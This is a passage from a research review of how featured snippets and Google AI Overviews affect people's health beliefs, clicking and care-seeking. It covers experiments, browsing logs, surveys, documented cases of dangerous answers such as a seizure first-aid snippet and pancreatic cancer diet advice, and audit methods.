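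In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave that name to the influence of single answers, whether from a box, a voice assistant or a chatbot. They asked American voters to choose between two candidates in an Australian election they knew little about. In one experiment, 177 people searched a set of results that favoured neither candidate. For some of them, a box at the top stated that one candidate was better. By the researchers' measure, votes among people shown the box shifted 38.6% towards the favoured candidate, while votes among those without it did not change significantly.

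The headline figure makes the effect sound bigger than it was. When the same participants rated their preference on an 11-point scale, the average moved from 0.08 to 0.97, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Although the box changed their votes, their opinions of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not shift significantly towards the favoured one.

In another experiment, with 421 people, the search results favoured one candidate. Votes shifted 44.1% without a box and 48.7% with a box that agreed with the results, which is not a significant difference. Epstein and colleagues suspected that the biased results had already persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded. If so, a wrong box does most of its harm when the links below it are balanced or correct. This is hard to reconcile with the melatonin experiment's hint that people reject a box when the links disagree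 with it. But voters choosing between two strangers have no outside knowledge, so they may be easier to persuade than people looking up a familiar remedy.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* is the largest of the three studies and the only one about AI summaries. It reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults on four health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Everyone saw twelve invented search results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some people also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had been told to write from those results, stressing only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was already on the page.

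The summaries still changed people's attitudes. On a six-point scale, people who read a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than those who saw no summary, and people who read a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference between the two kinds of summary is about half a standard deviation, which is the fairer comparison with the 0.70 from the snippet experiment on opinions. Summaries of harms also made people less willing to consume the product, but summaries of benefits had no significant effect on their intentions.

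The researchers placed the summary either at the top of the page or in the middle. The top position had a slightly stronger effect on attitudes, but position made no significant difference to intentions or support for regulation. The published averages imply that a summary in the middle had between half and two-thirds as much effect on attitudes as one at the top. Most of the summary's influence therefore seems to come from putting a short, one-sided digest on the page, and only some from people reading it first.

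That result weakens the idea that an answer box gets its authority from being at the top of the page, but doesn't refute it, because a mid-page summary still stood out from the links and still had the heading "AI Overview". The participants also couldn't open any results, and they were browsing because the researchers had asked them to. Someone deciding whether to give raw milk to a child might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry.

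### Comparing the snippet with the overview

The two treatment experiments measured the effect of a wrong answer box differently. Accuracy fell by 30 points from people's own earlier answers after they saw a wrong snippet, while it was 23 points lower in a group shown a wrong overview than in a group without one. The smaller figure for overviews therefore doesn't by itself show that people are a little more wary of AI. It is fairer to compare final answers with and without the wrong box in both experiments, but this makes the gap between the two effects larger and no easier to interpret.

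| | Snippet experiment, 2022 | Overview experiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | Four, of which two work | Three, of which one works |
| Ordinary results | Fixed, with a balance of right and wrong | Live, with more saying "yes" than "no" |
| Could people open pages? | No | Yes |
| When the box was wrong | On every page of that kind | When the participant sought a direct answer |
| Correct without a box | 65.6% | 65.9% |
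| Correct with a wrong box | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Difference | 33 points | 23 points |

Nearly every row contains a possible explanation unrelated to AI. People in the overview experiment could open pages, and some may have corrected themselves by doing so. Some may never have seen the false answer. A third of them looked up melatonin, which hardly anyone got wrong. The almost identical accuracy without a box is a coincidence, since the questions and search results differed.

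The samples are also too small for a reliable comparison. By a rough calculation, the ten-point gap between the two effects has a margin of error of about 20 points. Even if the experiments had been identical in every other way, overviews could be much less influential than snippets, or somewhat more.

### The same text in both boxes

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, came close to the fairest test, which is to show people identical text in both boxes. They collected ratings from a large sample of American adults in March and April 2024, shortly before Google released AI Overviews widely in the United States. The text was Google's own AI-written answers to nine queries, with the citations removed. The researchers showed it to 814 people as an AI answer and told them that AI had written it. They showed the same text to another 842 people in the format of a featured snippet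 and told them that AI had not written it.

Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The snippet version averaged 0.043 points higher on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, and their main analysis finds the gap statistically significant. But that analysis treats each person's ratings of nine answers as if they came from nine different people. This is a milder form of the error in the 2022 snippet paper.

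Li and Aral ran a check that avoids the problem. They randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a trust gap as large as the real one. This happened about 27% of the time, so the difference in trust could easily be noise. There was stronger evidence of a difference in willingness to share the answer with a friend, which was 0.141 points higher for the snippet version (p = 0.024 on the same check). People may be slightly more reluctant to share something they know came from AI, even if they find it about as believable.

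This is the best available evidence that people extend their trust in snippets to overviews. The researchers had told people which answers came from AI, so a missed label is unlikely to explain the tiny gap. The experiment came before the widely reported errors that followed the American launch, so public attitudes may have changed since.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about health. Only one of the nine queries asked for medical advice, on how often adults need vaccines. For that query, the AI version did not significantly lower trust, although it did make people less willing to share the answer. The text mistakenly said that a tetanus booster every ten years is recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the article Google had cited for it recommended boosters for a much wider range of ages. The experiment didn't test the same text as an ordinary result, so it can't show whether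 either kind of box made people trust the text more. The researchers also recorded clicks and the time people spent on each page, but not whether an answer changed anyone's mind. Similar ratings don't guarantee similar decisions, since votes in the election experiment shifted while opinions of the candidates barely changed.

No published trial appears to have shown people the same health text as a featured snippet and as an AI Overview and then recorded what they decided about a treatment. Such a trial would need more people than the existing experiments had. If 33% of people answered correctly after a wrong snippet and 43% after a wrong overview, roughly as in the two experiments by Bink's teams, researchers would need about 370 people for each type of box to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The snippet experiment had 96 people in total, and the overview experiment had 81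 in the group that saw only the overview.

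## What browsing records and surveys show about trust and checking

Browsing records cover searches people make for their own reasons, so they are a better guide than experiments to how often readers look beyond an answer box. Surveys show what people think of the answers, to the extent that they are willing to say.

### Tracking 900 people for a month

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruited 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. Throughout March 2025 the software logged the address and time of every web page they opened, about 2.5 million visits in all, including 91,121 to Google search pages. Pew had no copies of the pages, so in April its researchers reran all 68,879 distinct searches and noted which ones produced an AI Overview. Pew reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) that 12,593 of the searches did, or 18%.

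The researchers then worked out each person's next action from the next address in the log. They counted an address that matched one of the first three links in the overview as a click on a cited source, and one that matched any other link on the first page as a click on a result. "Ending the session" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds.

| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
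|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

88% of the overviews cited at least three sources, so a shortage of links doesn't explain the 1%. But the matching probably missed some clicks. If someone clicked a link in March that had dropped off the first page by April, Pew counted the click as a visit to an unrelated site. The matching could also miss clicks on an overview's fourth or fifth source. Repeating the searches weeks later must have put some pages in the wrong column, which would usually make the two columns look more alike than they were.

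### What the controls do and don't rule out

In Pew's data, Google showed an overview for 8% of one- or two-word searches, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop wants a link, but a person asking how many ounces are in a pound just needs a number. Results pages with overviews might therefore get fewer clicks even if nobody looked at the overview.

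*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the academic version of the study, addresses part of this problem with regression, which estimates the difference associated with the overview while holding other things constant. The model controls for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's own tendency to click. The last control is important because, by the model's estimate, a person one standard deviation above average in this tendency had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. With these controls, the overview was still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions.

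The published coefficients also show that the gap depends on the query. For a search of three keywords, the odds of clicking a result were about 46% lower when an overview appeared. For a ten-word question such as "what should I do if my baby hits their head", they were only about 21% lower. The second figure is rough because it sums several uncertain estimates. Still, the popular summary of the study, that overviews halve clicks, may overstate the difference for the full questions that worried people ask.

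The study can't establish that overviews cause people to click less, and its researchers don't claim that it does. Their controls cover the form of a query but not what the person wanted. "What is a normal temperature for a baby" and "what is the best treatment for baby reflux" have the same number of words and the same grammar, but one line can answer the first, while the second takes some reading. If Google shows overviews more often for questions like the first, results pages with overviews will get fewer clicks even if the overviews have no effect.

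Pew published no separate figures for health searches. The typical overview in its data was 67 words long, less than a quarter of the average length that Agnoli and colleagues found for health questions.

### Did featured snippets do the same?

Gleason, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Google the Gatekeeper*, came closer to measuring a causal effect. Between April and December 2020, their browser extension saved the results pages that participants saw. After cleaning, they had 477,485 pages from 1,756 people. They used a language model to find pairs of nearly identical queries (identical in the example they print) where one page had a featured snippet at the top and the other had an ordinary link. This left 3,330 matches. They adjusted the comparison for the topic, the other features on the page and what the person had done on the previous search.

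Snippets lowered the share of pages with a click by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9). People also spent 3.7 seconds longer on the page, which suggests they read the snippet. However, this time estimate is more vulnerable to hidden differences between the queries.

Without the matching, the gaps would have been 10 points and about 11 seconds. Matching made an even larger difference for knowledge panels, the boxes of facts beside the results. Pages with a panel had a click rate 12 points lower, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero once Gleason and colleagues compared similar queries. Pew's seven-point gap is smaller than that 12-point gap, and Pew's controls were much cruder.

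Snippets and overviews are both associated with fewer clicks, but the two studies can't show which discourages clicking more. People in the snippet study clicked something on 52.5% of pages, compared with 15% of pages without an overview in Pew's study. Some of this difference comes from the methods, because Gleason's team dropped searches that people immediately followed with another search and could match clicks against the real page. A fall of about seven points is nearly half of Pew's click rate but only an eighth of the snippet study's, so comparing the falls as percentages would make overviews seem to discourage clicking far more than the evidence supports. The studies also can't show whether overviews hold attention in the same way as snippets, because Pew did not report time on the page.

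### What people say about trust

Survey answers suggest that people have moderate trust in AI search summaries. Of the Americans who had seen them by August 2025, 53% had at least some trust in them, including 6% who trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or none, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. In a YouGov survey, most people did not rate AI summaries as more trustworthy than traditional results. About one in five did, and 33% rated them as less trustworthy.

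Exposure to AI summaries has grown since. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults said in August 2026 that they saw the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. Some of the rise may come from people learning to notice them.

The most relevant survey on health comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which questioned 1,653 US adults in April 2025. Among those who look up health information online, 65% had seen an AI answer at the top of the results. Of this group, 63% had found AI health information reliable, although only 8% chose "very reliable". The centre's announcement attributes the 63% to "most Americans", but *ASAPH W24 AI and PCP Items* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025) shows that the question went only to the 1,032 people who had seen such answers.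 The question also asked how reliable people had *found* the information. Few readers can tell whether a health answer was right, so a good rating may mean only that nothing obvious went wrong.

The same survey seems to contradict the browsing records. In the survey, 65% said they always or often click links after reading an AI answer, and 8% said they rarely or never do. In Pew's logs, people clicked a result or a cited source on 9% of pages with an overview.

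Part of this gap probably arises because people overstate how often they check sources, since checking sounds responsible. The figures also differ because Annenberg counted people and asked about health, while Pew counted visits on every topic. A person who looks up football scores twenty times a day has a large effect on Pew's figure and none on Annenberg's. People may check more when their health is involved. When Bink's team asked participants to look up a treatment, 64% of those shown only the wrong overview opened at least one result. The real rate for health searches at home probably lies between 9% and 65%, a range too wide to be very useful. Pew could narrow it by publishing the click rate for health queries alone.

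KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had used AI tools for advice on their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted such tools to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who trust AI are presumably more likely to ask it for advice. Google shows overviews to both groups, so a survey of people who chose to consult an AI will tend to overstate how much the average reader trusts an overview.

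### Who acts without seeing a clinician

The largest of these surveys on skipped care, by the health organisation West Health and the polling company Gallup, covered more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had skipped a visit because of the AI's response. The question was about a provider they "otherwise would have seen", so the figure excludes people who had never planned to go.

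Only 4% of these users strongly trusted the accuracy of the advice. Even if all of them had skipped a visit to a provider, about 10% of recent users must have skipped one without strongly trusting the AI. A survey of trust would therefore miss many of the people whose behaviour changed. Money may be part of the reason they skipped visits, since 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit.

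Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their headline finding that 25% have ever used AI for health. The projection implies about 100 million recent users, or well over a third of American adults. If only 25% have ever used AI for health, the projection should be at most about 9 million. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 respondents for the question on skipped visits, which also suggests a base much wider than 25%. Perhaps many people who read AI summaries in search results don't think of themselves as having used an AI tool.

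The survey can't separate overviews from chatbots either. Recent users named general chatbots most often (61%), followed by AI inside web search (55%), and many used both. A skipped visit also isn't necessarily harmful. Some of those visits would have been for colds, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone got worse.

In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among all adults under 30, 21% had used AI for such advice and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

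### A pregnancy survey and a reversed figure

Pregnancy should be a good test of whether people check what they read online, because most women in antenatal care see a clinician regularly. Giacometti, Galfano and colleagues (2024), in *Internet use by pregnant women during prenatal care*, surveyed 302 women who had just given birth at one hospital in São Paulo. Of these, 278 had looked up pregnancy or childbirth online. Among those 278, 84% rated the information's relevance to their decisions as medium, high or very high, including 60% who chose medium.

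Hu and colleagues reversed a survey finding when they reported, as quoted earlier, that 42% of women checked online information with their doctors. The 42.1% in the survey were women who used the internet to check what their doctor had told them. Of the women who searched online, 88.1% had discussed what they looked up with their doctor, so the survey does not show that women rely on Google alone.

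The Brazilian rate of discussing online information with a professional is probably higher than in most places. About 97% of the women had a university degree, and the researchers excluded women who needed intensive care or whose babies had poor outcomes. In a Dutch survey of 365 people, which *Navigating Pregnancy* summarises, only half had discussed online information with a professional. The results also depend on how the question is asked. Annenberg found that 12% of Americans who look up health information always or often discuss it with their doctor, but about 80% do so at least rarely, which is much closer to the Brazilian result. Giacometti's team collected the answers in 2018, years before AI Overviews existed, so the survey is evidence about online information in general.

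### From "did not click" to "believed"

Suppose the parent of the child with the bumped head reads an overview that advises keeping the child awake, then closes the browser. The parent may have believed the advice, thought it sounded wrong and phoned a nurse, or already known what to do and only wanted the clinic's number. Pew's log would look the same in each case. A parent who typed a second search to check the advice would also count as not clicking.

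Researchers knew long before AI summaries that people who leave a results page without clicking may or may not have found what they needed. They call it "good abandonment" when the page has met the person's need. In a 2012 study by Diriye and colleagues, which Gleason and colleagues cite, people abandoned 22% of their searches and were satisfied in only 38% of those cases. Answer boxes have probably raised that share, but leaving without clicking is still weak evidence that someone was satisfied, and even weaker evidence that they believed what they read.

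Pew's data on when people stopped browsing are a little more informative. People stopped after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of those without. If the overview caused the whole difference, and everyone it caused to stop did so because they accepted the answer, that would mean people accepted the answer in ten of every hundred visits to pages with an overview. Both assumptions probably make this estimate too high. But it leaves out people who accept an answer and then search for something else, so the true number could also be higher.

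Opening a cited page does not prove that a reader doubts the overview, because they may already believe it and want more detail. They may then skim the page for the sentence that agrees with it.

An extension like Gleason's could collect better data by saving the overview each person saw and occasionally asking, before and after a health search, what they thought the answer was and how sure they were. That would distinguish readers who changed their minds from those who already knew the answer or didn't believe the overview. The extension could also hide overviews from a randomly chosen half of the participants to show whether the overviews caused the differences.

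To find out whether anyone acted on the answer, researchers would have to link participants' searches, with their consent, to their later care. Records of appointments, prescriptions, emergency visits and calls to poison centres could show whether people who saw a wrong overview took longer to seek help than people with the same question who saw a correct one or none. But if one overview in ten thousand contained a dangerous error, Pew's entire month of tracking would have captured about one, and it might not have been about health. At that rate, a study of injuries would need records from millions of searches, which Google has and outside researchers generally don't.

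## Documented cases of dangerous answers

In October 2021 a Twitter user searched Google for "had a seizure now what" and posted a screenshot of the featured snippet. It came from University of Utah Health, a large hospital system, and listed four actions: hold the person down or try to stop their movements, put something in their mouth, give CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure, and give them food or water. The Utah page listed these as things not to do, but Google's software had copied the list without the words that introduced it.

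*First Aid for Seizures*, a guide from the CDC, the main US public health agency, also warns against holding the person down, which can injure either person, and putting an object in their mouth, which can damage the teeth or jaw. It advises against mouth-to-mouth breathing because people usually start breathing again on their own after a seizure, and against giving food or water before the person is fully alert because they could choke.

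The correct first aid for a seizure is mostly to protect the person and wait. A helper should stay, clear away anything that could cause injury, and gently turn the person onto their side with their mouth pointing to the ground, which keeps the airway clear. The helper should also put something soft under the head, loosen anything tight around the neck, and time the seizure. Most seizures last only a few minutes and don't need an ambulance. One is needed if the seizure lasts more than five minutes, is the person's first, happens in water, or is soon followed by another, or if the person is pregnant. The snippet contained none of this, so a reader who ignored all four of its instructions would still not have known when to call for help.

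The screenshot spread because the user had posted it next to the original page, which made the mistake obvious. Google then removed the snippet. The Utah page could stay in the ordinary results because Google applies its snippet policies only to the box. Someone had to open the source to discover the error, and a person helping a relative in convulsions is unlikely to do that.

### How copying reversed the meaning

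The Utah page listed four items, such as "hold the person down", under a single negative phrase. Once the software separated the items from that phrase, they read as instructions. The CDC guide starts every item with "don't", so a program could copy any line by itself and keep the warning.

The snippet still contained clues that it was originally a list of things not to do. The item about putting something in the mouth warned that this can cause tooth or jaw injuries, which would be odd in advice to do it. The last item was to give food or water "until they are alert again", which makes sense only after "do not". A calm reader might have noticed these clues, but this seems unlikely because participants in Bink's first experiment rated wrong snippets as highly credible.

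The hospital's advice was right, and every word in the snippet came from its page, so choosing a better source would not have helped. The snippet would also have passed a check that only looked for its words on the cited page.

Accurate advice can also become dangerous, even with no words cut, when it appears under the wrong question. In 2022 Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* described a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" The top of the page showed CDC advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC meant with tweezers, but under that question the advice looked like confirmation that using teeth was fine.

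Google announced two changes to snippets that year. One used a language model to check whether several high-quality sources agreed on a fact before Google put it in a snippet. The other detected questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and Google said it had cut the number of snippets on such questions by 40%. The false-premise check might help with the tick question, although that question asks whether something is possible rather than assuming it is. The agreement check might not have caught the seizure error. Many first-aid pages mention the same four actions, so software that missed the "do not" on one page could miss it on the others and count the pages as agreeing.

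After these changes, the answer could still depend on how the user phrased the query. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds* reports an investigation in which differently phrased queries returned conflicting snippets from the same source, some of them about health. When a page discusses both sides of a question, someone who searches for confirmation may get the passage that supports their view.

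### The Guardian's investigation

The best-known cases involving AI Overviews come from an investigation that the British newspaper *The Guardian* published in early January 2026. Its journalists ran a range of health searches and showed the overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's story on the findings. Several of these reviewers found wrong or misleading advice.

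In the most serious example, an overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. The pancreas helps digest food, and people with this cancer often lose a lot of weight. They generally need more calories, and fat is the most concentrated source. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists considered the advice the opposite of standard guidance and thought it could make patients more likely to die.

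The advice also sounds sensible, which makes it more dangerous. Many people have heard that fatty food is bad for them, and doctors do recommend low-fat diets for some other digestive conditions. Gemini may have mixed up advice for different patients or repeated a page that was wrong, but the answer alone does not show which.

Another search was for the normal range for liver blood tests, which measure several substances in the blood. The overview gave many figures with little explanation. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* recounts experts' objections that the ranges vary with age, sex, ethnicity and the specific test, and that some of the figures differed substantially from accepted guidance. Someone with significant liver disease could compare their results with the wrong range, decide that they were healthy and skip a follow-up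 appointment. Liver disease can progress without obvious symptoms, so the patient might have no other reason to go back.

In a third case, an overview listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A Pap test checks cells from the cervix for signs of cervical cancer. It occasionally picks up abnormal cells from the vagina, but a clear result does not rule out vaginal cancer. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, called the answer "completely wrong information". Travel Tomorrow reports that experts are concerned errors about women's cancer tests could lead people to disregard real symptoms. A woman with unusual bleeding and a recent clear Pap test might conclude that she had already been checked for vaginal cancer.

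The evidence on mental health is harder to judge. Stephen Buckley of the charity Mind said that some overviews on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice" and could lead people to avoid seeking help. Buckley is well placed to recognise bad advice, but Search Engine Journal's account does not quote the overviews, so readers cannot tell whether they recommended something harmful, left out a warning or used a tone that would put people off.

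### Google's reply

Google disputed the findings. A spokesperson said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". From what the company could see, the spokesperson said, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Google also said the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with other search features, including featured snippets. It promised to act when an overview misinterpreted a page or missed context.

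The complaint that the screenshots were incomplete could be fair in some cases. If the liver overview said further down that ranges vary between patients, criticism of it would be weaker, though not everyone would have read that far. The complaint is less convincing for the pancreatic diet, because advice to avoid food a patient needs is wrong unless the missing part contradicted it.

Linking to reputable sources is not much of a defence either, because the seizure snippet came from Utah's hospital system, which is a reputable source. If overviews are as accurate as snippets, Google has not made its answers worse on average, but it also hasn't fixed a problem that had been public for years.

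The Guardian found that repeating a search could produce a different overview based on different sources, which makes the dispute difficult for outsiders to settle. A correct overview today is therefore not evidence that yesterday's screenshot was misleading. Google could publish the full text of the disputed overviews if it kept a copy.

### What Google removed

By Sunday 11 January, Google had stopped showing overviews for two near-identical questions about normal results, one for "liver blood tests" and the other for "liver function tests". Gizmodo checked both the following Tuesday and found short excerpts from traditional search results instead. These may have been featured snippets, in which case Google had replaced a new kind of answer box with an older one. A snippet can also give a normal range without mentioning that it depends on the patient.

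The Guardian then tried shorter versions of the query, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" ("lft" stands for liver function test). These still produced overviews at first (TechBriefly, 2026). Those overviews later disappeared too, which ContentGrip, in *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries*, took as a sign that Google was reacting to each complaint. Android Authority (2026) also found that Google had removed overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches in general.

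Removing overviews for one search phrase at a time can have only a limited effect, because people word the same question in so many ways. Someone with a lab printout, for example, may search for just an enzyme and a number. The number of overviews also makes this approach difficult. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 146 million results pages in which the software company Ahrefs found overviews on 44.1% of medical queries, more than twice the rate for all queries.

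Google would not discuss individual removals. It said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information often accurate and supported by reputable sources. That may be true without addressing the experts' objection to the liver overview, because a range that is accurate for the adults one laboratory tested can be dangerous for a reader who isn't like them.

After AI Overviews launched in the United States in 2024 and suggested putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, Google said it would reduce the range of queries that triggered the overviews. It announced no change as broad after the liver cases.

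### Later reports and a flood of phone calls

In February 2026, The Guardian followed up with a report on Google's health disclaimers. The same month, Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* noted that the Canadian Medical Association called AI-generated health advice "dangerous". When Futurism asked Google whether to trust AI Overviews on health, the overview cited The Guardian's investigation. Google's snippet about King Obama had also cited a news story about Google's own mistake, but this time the answer was a useful warning.

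In July the American charity Common Sense Media rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "unacceptable risk" for children. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on and analysed more than 2,100 AI responses, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Among other problems, they found that the AI mishandled questions from children in a mental health crisis. Google rejected the charity's claims. The finding gives some support to Buckley's complaint about mental health answers, although it covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews.

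In France, where Google launched AI Overviews on 23 July 2026, the reported problem was needless alarm. An Agence France-Presse story, Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), describes poison centres overwhelmed by anxious callers with trivial questions, such as whether they could eat a yoghurt that was a day out of date or a salad that had had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, said that at least half of callers mentioned having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed minor, but said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

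| Poison centre | Reported rise in calls |
|---|---|
| Paris | Up to more than 100% since 23 July |
| Marseille | 78% in July and August, 140% more recently |
| Bordeaux | 51% in July and August |
| Lyon | 33% in July and August |
| Toulouse | 22% in July and August |

The timing is good evidence that overviews played a large part. French people could use ChatGPT before July, so chatbots alone would not easily explain a sudden jump when overviews arrived. But the size of the rise varies greatly between cities, which a single national launch can't explain. The centres may also have been busy that summer for other reasons.

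These answers could harm other people who need a poison centre, though each may have seemed harmless or even careful because sending someone to one is usually safe advice. Katharina Von Fabeck, who runs the Marseille centre, said it has only one line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The centre gets 40 calls an hour in the evening, and at night one person answers the phone. Staff are exhausted, and two doctors in Paris have given up the work. In October the French centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to cope.

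### Which failures need generated text?

These cases go wrong in different ways, and most of the failures can happen without AI-written text. The table also includes two errors by Google's AI from earlier in the report: the unsupported advice to keep a child awake after a bumped head, and the answer that attributed the risks of continuing a pregnancy to abortion.

| Failure | Case | Could a featured snippet do the same? |
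|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | Seizure first aid | Yes, and one did |
| Right advice, wrong situation | Removing a tick with teeth | Yes, and one did |
| Missing exception | Liver test ranges | Yes, if the passage leaves out how patients differ |
| Wrong test | Pap test for vaginal cancer | Yes, if the page is wrong or answers another question |
| Reversed advice | Diet in pancreatic cancer, risks of abortion | Only if the page is wrong or the software cuts out a "not" |
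| Unsupported addition | Keeping a child awake | No |
| False reassurance | Liver test ranges, Pap test | Yes |
| False alarm | French poison centre calls | Yes, if it quotes a cautious page |

The last two rows describe an answer's effect on the reader, so they overlap with the rows above. For example, the liver overview left out an exception and so gave false reassurance. The table omits the mental health cases because their wording is unknown.

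The only errors that require generated text are reversing a complete, correct statement and adding a claim that no source contains. The abortion answer is an example of the first, and the advice about keeping a child awake is an example of the second. The pancreatic diet might be another example, but it could also have come from a bad page that a snippet could have copied. The Guardian's cases are therefore good evidence that overviews can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that they fail in ways snippets didn't.

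Generated text makes some of the failures it shares with snippets harder to spot. The seizure snippet contained an awkward phrase because the software had copied it from a sentence with the opposite meaning. If Gemini had dropped the same "not", it would probably have written four fluent instructions. Checking an overview may also mean opening several pages instead of one, and the reader may still be unsure whether a claim came from any of them.

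Missing context is a problem throughout AI-written health advice, and it can make an answer unsafe even when every sentence in it is true. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a study of chatbots, describes an answer about a child who had swallowed a penny. The answer assumed that the object was one penny, when it might have been several objects or a button battery, which is far more dangerous. Another answer discussed sciatica in pregnancy without mentioning that back pain can be a sign of premature labour.

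### Why cases give no error rate

Journalists and charities found most of these examples by looking for errors. The Guardian did not choose its searches at random, and accurate overviews did not get news coverage. Four bad answers could come from a system that is wrong once in ten searches or once in ten thousand. Google's "vast majority" could likewise mean 80% or 99.99%. Audits are a better way to estimate how often overviews are wrong.

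The health charities had also been worried for some time. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* lists concerns from 70 organisations, including charities and parts of the National Health Service, that attended an online meeting in March 2025. They feared that people who read only an overview could suffer worse health. They also said that overviews had affected traffic to their own websites and support lines, which gives them an interest beyond accuracy. This doesn't make Jewell wrong about the diet, but it suggests that The Guardian sought comments from people who already expected to find problems.

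The known cases probably overrepresent errors that are easy to notice or publicize. A screenshot of a reversed instruction is striking, and a large charity can identify a mistake about its own disease in seconds. A slightly wrong dose for a rare condition, in a language with few health journalists, could stay online for months. A collection of cases can therefore exaggerate how often answers are wrong while missing whole groups of errors.

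### Has an answer box injured anyone?

None of the cases above includes a confirmed injury. The experts who spoke to The Guardian described what could happen to a patient who followed the advice. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, summarises the investigation and warns that errors could worsen health or increase deaths, but it identifies no victim. The French doctors said that delays on the phone could have serious consequences, but the news story reports no patient harmed by a delay.

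The lack of confirmed injuries is weak evidence that nobody has been hurt. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel to report it, and independent researchers can't measure it. To confirm an injury, an investigator would need to know what the box contained, whether the patient acted on it, and whether the patient would otherwise have been all right. The box's contents are often lost within a day, since the same search may produce a different overview.

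How easily harm can be traced to a search answer depends on the type of error. If someone holds down a relative during a seizure and dislocates their shoulder, the hospital may record only an injury during a seizure. A patient with pancreatic cancer who eats too little and becomes too weak for chemotherapy looks like many other patients with the disease. False reassurance is the hardest to trace, because the harm comes from not seeing a doctor. The patient may turn up a year later with advanced liver disease and not remember the search.

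Poison centres could be an exception to Menczer's argument. Staff at French centres already record every call under a set of codes, and many callers volunteer that they consulted an AI. If the centres also recorded which tool the caller used and what it advised, they could count real poisonings in which the caller had followed a wrong answer, though they would still miss anyone who felt reassured and never called.

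## Audits of featured snippets and of both boxes on the same page

Audits can give a rate, which cases reported in the news can't, because researchers choose the queries before seeing any answers and then grade them all. The rate applies only to the kind of query they chose.

### How an audit works

Hu and colleagues, for example, audited pregnancy and baby care searches. Outsiders can't see Google's query logs, so the team started with a public collection of 10.4 million Bing searches. They kept queries of at least three words that mentioned babies or pregnancy, removed near-duplicates, and used a language model to discard those about animals, celebrities or fictional characters. That left 9,516 queries, of which 1,850 began with a question word. From these they sampled up to 100 of each question type on each topic, for a total of 1,037. They also wrote neutral, positive and negative versions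 of 157 yes/no questions, such as "Can infants have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?", which brought the total to 1,508.

Google can tailor results to a person's location and search history, so auditors hold both constant. Hu's team ran every query from a New York internet address on 8 and 9 April 2025, without logging in to a Google account. In an earlier test with 528 other queries, the team found no significant differences in search results between five American cities.

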